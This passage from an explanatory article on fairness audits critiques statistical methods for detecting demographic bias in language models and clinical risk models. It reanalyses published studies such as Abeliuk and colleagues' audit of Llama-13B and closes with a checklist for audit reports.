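The labels had small effects. On a five-point scale, Claude's prognoses were 0.055 points worse for Black patients than for White patients, and 0.029 points better for Asian patients. GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was 0.052 points more invasive for Hispanic patients than for White patients, and Gemini's was 0.026 points more invasive for Black patients. The researchers compared labels within the same X-ray, so including a random effect for each X-ray made the tests more sensitive. For example, Gemini recommended slightly less invasive treatment for women, but the difference met the study's 1% significance threshold only when the analysis accounted for the X-rays.

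Saravi and colleagues also tested whether the effects of race differed between women and men, using a joint test of four product terms for each model and outcome. None was significant (all p ≥ 0.053). This is good evidence against large interactions but not against small ones. The standard error for Claude's race effects on prognosis was 0.007, and for an interaction it would be about twice that. A test at the 5% level would therefore have 80% power to detect a single interaction only if it were at least about 0.04 points, which is about as large as the race effects.

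Counting how often answers change can exaggerate the effect of identity. GPT-5.4's confidence score changed in 45.6% of comparisons between a labelled version and the "Not stated" version, but it also changed for 369 of the 705 X-rays (52.3%) when the only difference was whether the empty fields appeared. Comparing one label with another is more informative than comparing a label with no label.

Unlike the radiology study, this one did not check the models' answers against correct ones, so it measured sensitivity to labels rather than accuracy. The models often disagreed even without labels. Claude diagnosed deep tooth decay in 82% of cases, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed impacted teeth in more than 80%.

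Even with correct answers, an identity swap can't detect problems in real people's data. Suppose clinics that treat mostly group B have older X-ray machines, and a model makes more errors on their images. Swapping labels wouldn't reveal this gap because each image stays the same, and if the model never received the patient's group, the measured effect would be exactly zero. Swapping stated labels also misses clues such as names and ways of speaking. Saravi and colleagues note that a different prompt could change the results. An audit should therefore pair a swap experiment with data from real people in each group.

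### Unfairness values from shuffled groups

Another type of audit accounts for the effects of treatment guided by a risk model. If a model correctly predicts that a patient will become seriously ill without treatment, and treatment prevents the illness, the records will show a false positive. Groups that receive more treatment, or benefit more from it, will seem to have more false positives.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, therefore compare predictions with what would have happened without treatment. They estimate this from untreated patients, giving more weight to those who resemble treated ones. An untreated patient with a 75% chance of treatment gets a weight of 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4, and so also represents three similar patients who were treated. The method relies on three assumptions:

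- Consistency: an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the one that patient would have without treatment.
- Positivity: every type of patient had some chance of going untreated.
- Ignorability: treated and untreated patients with the same recorded information would have had the same risk without treatment.

Wastvedt and colleagues calculate the gap in error rates between every pair of intersectional groups and summarize the gaps by their average, maximum or variance. They then shuffle the demographic labels among patients many times, keeping all other data the same, and recalculate the summary each time. The unfairness value, or u-value, is the share of shuffles in which the observed summary exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if the observed average gap is 15 points, the tolerance is 10 points and the shuffled average is below 5 points in 300 of 1,000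 shuffles, the u-value is 0.30.

A low u-value is meant as evidence that unfairness is within the tolerance, as in the equivalence tests described earlier, but small groups can also produce one. Suppose chance alone produces a maximum gap of at least 20 points in every shuffle. An observed maximum of 28 points would never exceed a shuffled maximum by more than 10, so the u-value would be 0, even if the model's true error rate were 15 points higher for one group.

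Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a COVID-19 risk model, using data on 3,519 patients in six groups defined by age and race. With a tolerance of 10 points, the u-values for the average and maximum gaps were high. Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients.

In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) adapted the method for models that don't guide a treatment. They tested a model that predicts whether patients with glaucoma will have surgery within six months. Among patients who had surgery, the model correctly identified 78% of White women but only 45% of White men. Yet the u-values were close to zero, and Souligne and Subbian concluded that the observed gaps were consistent with chance.

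That conclusion is doubtful. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, the two percentages are based on about 45 people each. An ordinary test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.001, or 0.007 after a Bonferroni correction for the six pairs of groups. The u-values can differ from this result because FairLogue compares error rates estimated with a model of the outcome, not the errors in the test set. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values tend towards zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, and that a low value is not definitive evidence of fairness.

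*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) applied the toolkit to two more tasks. The first was predicting strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The share of strokes correctly predicted differed by up to 9.4 percentage points between intersectional groups, compared with 1.8 by race and 3.2 by gender. All the u-values were near zero. The second task was predicting bleeding in 12,850 people taking antidepressants. The u-values for this task were zero for false positives but ranged from 0.14 to 0.315 for average gaps in false negatives.

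Souligne and Subbian concluded that most of the observed gaps were comparable to those expected if group membership were random. But by Wastvedt and colleagues' definition, u-values of 0.14 or more do not show that a gap is within the tolerance. The data on individual antidepressants were also limited, with 191 to 272 cases of bleeding for each drug.

The larger gaps between intersectional groups are to be expected, because the rate for each race is a weighted average of the rates for women and men of that race. If both analyses include the same people, the largest gap between intersectional groups is always at least as large as the largest gap by race or gender alone.

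Shuffling also doesn't show what causes a gap. In the speech example, shuffling would break the link between group and noise along with every other link between group and errors, so a gap much larger than the shuffled ones could still be due entirely to noise. FairLogue tries to rule out such explanations by adjusting for recorded characteristics, so its results depend on having recorded the right ones and modelled them correctly.

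### Whether race can be a cause

FairLogue treats group membership as something that could hypothetically be changed. Wastvedt and colleagues deliberately avoided this, arguing that the assumptions needed to imagine changing someone's race or gender are hard to justify. Their counterfactual concerns whether a patient receives treatment. Souligne and Subbian accept that group membership usually can't be changed, and say that u-values should not be interpreted as causal effects.

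The objection is common in research on health disparities. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that many authors do not consider race a well-defined intervention. Race can affect where people live, how others treat them and what care they receive, so it is unclear what would stay the same if someone's race were different. The label on a fictitious patient is easier to defend as a treatment because an experimenter can assign it at random. Other authors reject the premise that a cause must be something people can manipulate.

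VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, interpret the race coefficient in a regression that adjusts for early-life socioeconomic status. Under certain conditions, it measures how much inequality would remain if that status were distributed equally across racial groups. In *Rejoinder* (2014), they explain that this interpretation doesn't require imagining a change to race itself, and that the coefficient means something different if the regression adjusts for socioeconomic status later in life.

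An auditor can interpret an adjusted accuracy gap in the same way. The 2.5 points in the speech example are an estimate of the gap that would remain if the groups' recordings were equally noisy. The estimate would be wrong if something unmeasured, such as the type of phone, affected both noise and accuracy. The developer could check the estimate by recording people from both groups in the same quiet room with the same microphone.

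## Checking a published audit line by line

Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro published their audit of language models in January 2025. It applies the audit regression to real survey data, and its tables are detailed enough for readers to check the conclusions. But the regressions concern Llama-13B, which Meta released in 2023, so the coefficients are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Design and main results

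The profiles given to Llama-13B included age, gender, education, religion and political views. The model predicted presidential votes and opinions on abortion in both countries, and votes in a constitutional referendum in Chile. The best prompt overall was in English, with five random examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Information in the profile | President, US | President, Chile | Abortion, US | Abortion, Chile | Referendum, Chile |
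|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 69% | 63% | 51% | 63% |
| No political variables | 61% | 54% | 50% | 47% | 49% |

Abeliuk and colleagues first compared accuracy across groups defined by two attributes. Among older Chileans, for example, accuracy was 60% for men and 51% for women. For combinations of three or more attributes, they proposed logistic regression, the paper's main contribution to auditing. The table shows some results from their model without interaction terms, with odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients.

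| Group | Compared with | Chile: coefficient (p-value) | Chile: odds ratio | US: coefficient (p-value) | US: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.24 (0.017) | 0.79 | 0.01 (0.96) | 1.01 |
| Older adults | Young adults | −0.38 (0.04) | 0.68 | 0.11 (0.76) | 1.12 |
| Low income | High income | −0.01 (0.97) | 0.99 | −0.50 (0.032) | 0.61 |
| Religious | Not religious | −0.23 (0.03) | 0.79 | −0.23 (0.13) | 0.79 |
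| Left | No political identity | 1.09 (below 0.001) | 2.97 | 1.08 (below 0.001) | 2.94 |
| Center | No political identity | 0.11 (0.43) | 1.12 | −0.49 (0.054) | 0.61 |
| Right | No political identity | 1.15 (below 0.001) | 3.16 | 0.24 (0.34) | 1.27 |

In Chile, the odds of a correct prediction were also 40% lower for people with little education than for highly educated people (p = 0.001).

Some of the paper's conclusions about the two countries don't follow from these figures. Abeliuk and colleagues report that religion matters more in Chile, but its coefficient is −0.23 in both countries. It is significant only in Chile because the standard error is smaller there, at about 0.11 compared with about 0.15 in the United States. The gender gap looks larger in Chile, but if the US gender coefficient also has a standard error of about 0.15, the difference between the countries has a p-value of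 about 0.17. The researchers also list race as a significant influence in the United States, although its coefficient in this regression is only 0.12 (p = 0.51).

The paper identifies older religious women with little education as the Chilean group with the lowest accuracy by adding up the negative coefficients. These total −1.36, so the estimated odds of a correct prediction for this group are about a quarter of those for young, non-religious, highly educated men. The paper reports observed accuracy for at most two attributes at a time, so the result for this combination of four comes from a regression without interactions.

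The regression gives the right a slightly higher coefficient than the left, which is hard to reconcile with the observed accuracies. Among Chilean men, observed accuracy was 79% for the left and 65% for the right, a difference of 0.71 in log-odds. Among women, the difference was 0.65. Adjusting for other attributes could explain the discrepancy only if right-wing respondents were far older, less educated and more religious than left-wing ones. Publishing the number of people in each cell would help readers find the reason.

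### Adding up the interaction coefficients

Abeliuk and colleagues fitted further regressions with interaction terms, but they sometimes treat a negative interaction as if it meant low accuracy. To compare a group with the reference cell, a reader has to add its main effects to its interaction. The sums below use the published coefficients but do not appear in the paper.

| Group | Compared with | Sum | Result | Odds ratio |
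|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious women, Chile | Non-religious men | 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.52 | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| Left-wing people with low education, Chile | Highly educated people with no political identity | 1.913 − 0.103 − 1.394 | +0.42 | 1.52 |
| Religious left-wing people, Chile | Non-religious people with no political identity | 1.801 + 0.394 − 1.087 | +1.11 | 3.03 |
| Non-white women, US | White men | 0.443 + 0.150 − 0.590 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
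| Left-wing women, US | Left-wing men | −0.758 + 1.578 | +0.82 | 2.27 |

The result for religious women in Chile supports the paper's claim that the two disadvantages compound. Non-religious women and religious men both have slightly higher odds of a correct prediction than non-religious men, so almost the whole gap is at the intersection of gender and religion. This holds on the probability scale as well as the odds scale. For respondents in the reference category on every other attribute, the coefficients imply an interaction contrast of about −11 percentage points for the presidential vote and −13 for abortion.

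The interaction between low education and left-wing identity is much larger, at −1.394, but it has a different meaning. The same calculation for the presidential vote gives these accuracies:

| | High education | Low education |
|---|---|---|
| No political identity | 70% | 67% |
| Left | 94% | 78% |

Information that someone is on the left improves Llama's accuracy less when that person has little education, but still improves it. Abeliuk and colleagues describe a "stronger negative response" for left-wing people with low or medium education, which readers could easily take to mean that accuracy is lowest for them. In this regression, accuracy is lowest for people with low education and no political identity. The paper's discussion also claims a stronger negative response for centrists with low education, but their interaction coefficient is +0.034 (p = 0.93).

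The model predicts the answers of religious left-wing Chileans less well than those of non-religious left-wing people, with an odds ratio of 0.50, but much better than those of people with no political identity. The published p-value of 0.002 is for the interaction between religion and left-wing identity, not for the gap between religious and non-religious people on the left.

Abeliuk and colleagues' coefficients for the United States don't show the "pronounced racial bias" that they say especially affects non-white women. Non-white women have the same odds of a correct prediction as white men and 0.86 times the odds of white women. Non-white men stand out, with odds 1.56 times those of white men. Non-white women trail non-white men by 0.44 in log-odds and white women by only 0.15.

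Abeliuk and colleagues contradict themselves about left-wing women in the United States. In the results, they correctly write that the model predicts these women's answers more accurately than those of other groups. In the discussion, they describe left-wing women as "particularly negatively affected". In the same regression, accuracy is lowest for centrist women, whose odds of a correct prediction are about a third of those for men with no political identity.

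To test these sums, a reader needs the covariances between the coefficients, which the paper doesn't give. In the running example, the covariance between a main effect and the interaction was minus the main effect's variance. Assuming the same here gives these approximate results:

- Chile, religious women compared with religious men: −0.42, p below 0.001
- United States, left-wing women compared with left-wing men: +0.82, p = 0.01
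- United States, non-white women compared with non-white men: −0.44, p = 0.13

### Problems with the tables and the tests

The note under the Chilean table labels the numbers in parentheses as standard errors, but they are p-values. Several of them are 0.000, which is impossible for a standard error here, and the asterisks for significance make sense only if the numbers are p-values. A reader who believed the note would think the estimates were far more precise than they are. For example, the coefficient of −0.24 for women would seem to have a standard error of 0.017, but a p-value of 0.017 implies a standard error of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from −0.44 to −0.04.

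The US table has a different labelling problem. It lists high education as the reference category but also reports a coefficient for it in two of the three regressions. The actual reference must be another category, probably a tiny one, because the implied standard errors for medium and high education are about 0.6. The p-values compare each level of education with that unnamed category, so they can't support the paper's conclusion that education has no significant effect in the United States.

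The US audit is also small, as the researchers used only 660 of about 8,000 survey records. The interaction between race and gender has a p-value of 0.081, which implies a standard error of about 0.34. For the test to have 80% power, the interaction would have to be about 0.95 in size on the log-odds scale, equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.39. With all 8,000 records, the detectable size would fall to about 0.27. The study therefore can't show that non-white women face an extra disadvantage, though they could still face a substantial one.

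Abeliuk and colleagues say they focused on regressions with statistically significant interactions. They show three pairs of attributes for Chile and two for the United States, one of which is significant only at the 10% level. The eight attributes in each country form 28 pairs, which would require 72 product terms. If they tested all 72 and no interactions were real, about 3.6 terms in each country would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The paper shows five such terms for Chile and one for the United States. The smallest p-value is 0.002, while Holm's method would require one below 0.0007.

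The data could include up to three predictions about each Chilean and two about each American, but the paper describes no adjustment for repeated predictions about the same person. The table shows how some of the p-values would change if those predictions had a correlation of 0.2.

| Result | Published p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low education, Chile | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Women, Chile | 0.017 | 0.04 |
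| Religious, Chile | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Older adults, Chile | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Woman × religious, Chile | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Low income, US | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| Left × woman, US | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The true correlation is unknown, and the researchers could remove the guesswork by refitting the regressions with standard errors clustered by respondent.

### The random forest as a ceiling

To account for some groups being harder to predict than others, Abeliuk and colleagues trained their random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the survey data. They divided Llama's accuracy for each group by the forest's accuracy for that group, treating the forest's accuracy as an upper bound on how predictable the answers were.

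They measured the forest's accuracy in-sample, meaning on the people it was trained on, whose answers a forest can largely memorize. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) explains that each tree can overfit its training data without harming the forest's predictions for new cases, but that the forest's fit to its training data is then a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. In simulations, Barreñada found that forests often ranked their training cases almost perfectly.

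The difference between a model's score on its training data and its score on new data can be large. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* tested several models that predict blood clots in hospital patients. It used the C statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops a clot than to one who doesn't. The random forest scored 0.993 on its training data, the highest of five models, and 0.886 on new patients, the lowest. Logistic regression scored about 0.89 on both.

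The invented figures below show why this matters for comparisons between groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Forest's accuracy on new people | 80% | 64% |
| Forest's accuracy on its training data | 97% | 98% |
| Language model relative to forest, new people | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Language model relative to forest, training data | 0.77 | 0.61 |

When the forest is tested on new people, the language model's accuracy is equally close to the forest's in both groups, and the gap between groups arises because group 2 is harder to predict. Testing the forest on its own training data hides that difficulty, so the whole gap looks like a fault in the language model.

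This weakens two of the paper's arguments. The first is that the gender gap in Chile must be bias, because the forest was about equally accurate for men and women. A forest tested on its own training data could be equally accurate for both even if women's answers were harder to predict.

The second is that Llama did better on US data because its training data came mostly from the United States. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that the gap remained after they accounted for how predictable each dataset was, but they can't establish that with an in-sample forest. Their own experiment suggests that the gap may instead arise because political variables predict votes better in the United States than in Chile. Without those variables, the gap between the countries fell from 19 points to 7 for presidential votes and from 12 to 3 for abortion. With those variables alone, the model still predicted 87%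 of US presidential votes but only 59% of Chilean ones. Training data could still contribute, but this study can't separate the two causes.

A fairer benchmark would test the forest on people it had not seen. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained a standard machine-learning model on some participants and tested it on others. This was one of several benchmarks for their "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people based on their answers to about 500 questions. The twins were 75% accurate on a measure that gives credit for near misses, while random answers scored 63%. On different tasks, people who answered the same questions twice matched their earlier answers with 82% accuracy. Repeating questions is especially useful for an audit because it shows whether some groups give less consistent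 answers.

### Which findings survive

The best-supported findings are that, in both countries, Llama-13B predicted left-wing people's answers more accurately than those of people with no political identity, and that it was less accurate for Chileans with little education. Both would probably remain significant after adjusting for repeated answers. The lower accuracy for Chilean women is less certain, and the study doesn't show whether it reflects bias in the model or less predictable answers.

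The interaction between gender and religion in Chile is worth testing in new data. The gap between religious women and religious men is fairly clear, but the researchers may have selected this interaction from many. The evidence doesn't support the claim of racial bias against non-white women in the United States or the claim that left-wing women fare worse.

Later studies support the idea that language models rely heavily on political identity. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models on US policy questions and found the same reliance on partisanship. Accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations, such as Black Republicans,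 as we would expect if the models rely on stereotypes.

The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) similarly reports that simulated surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

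The evidence on other groups is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins based on GPT-4.1 were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, broadly consistent with the older results. But the twins were also more accurate for political moderates, whereas Llama was less accurate for centrists than for people on the left. The two studies asked different questions and measured accuracy differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. *SocioBench* (2025) found that models were generally less accurate for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania.

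The closest follow-up for Chile is *Emulating Public Opinion*, by González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025). They used a 2024 survey of 1,482 Chileans to test GPT-4o-mini for bias on 16 questions. They found no significant difference between women and men, and did not test any intersections. They also did not test education, which had the clearest demographic effect in the earlier study apart from politics.

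Their result also shows why an audit needs a simple baseline. GPT-4o-mini was 94.0% accurate on whether people trusted political parties, and its average precision (the share of predictions of each answer that were correct) was 88.3%. A model would get the same figures by predicting the most common answer for everyone, since 0.94 × 0.94 is 0.88. The same pattern appears for trust in Congress. On such questions, a gender gap in accuracy would measure only whether women and men differed in how often they chose the most common answer, not how well the model distinguished between people.

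### What an audit report should contain

Other fields have similar reporting problems. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* reviewed clinical trials that looked for patients who benefit more from a treatment. Of 41 articles that used nonlinear models such as logistic regression, at least 39 misinterpreted the interaction coefficient. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* examined 149 reports with such analyses. In 84, the researchers claimed to have planned at least one analysis in advance, but only three reports gave the expected direction of the effect. *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments* recommends that researchers routinely publish the estimate for every subgroup.

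An accuracy audit should report:

- the model version, the full prompt or decision threshold, and what counts as a correct prediction
- where the test cases came from, and how many records the auditor excluded and why
- the number of people, predictions and correct predictions in every cell, unless this would identify someone
- the reference group for each attribute, and coefficients with correctly labelled standard errors and their covariances
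- each group's accuracy and the gaps in percentage points, with confidence intervals
- every interaction tested, including non-significant ones, and which of them the auditor planned in advance
- how the analysis handled repeated predictions and multiple tests, and the smallest gap it could reliably detect
- the accuracy of a simple baseline for each group, and of any more advanced benchmark on people it was not trained on
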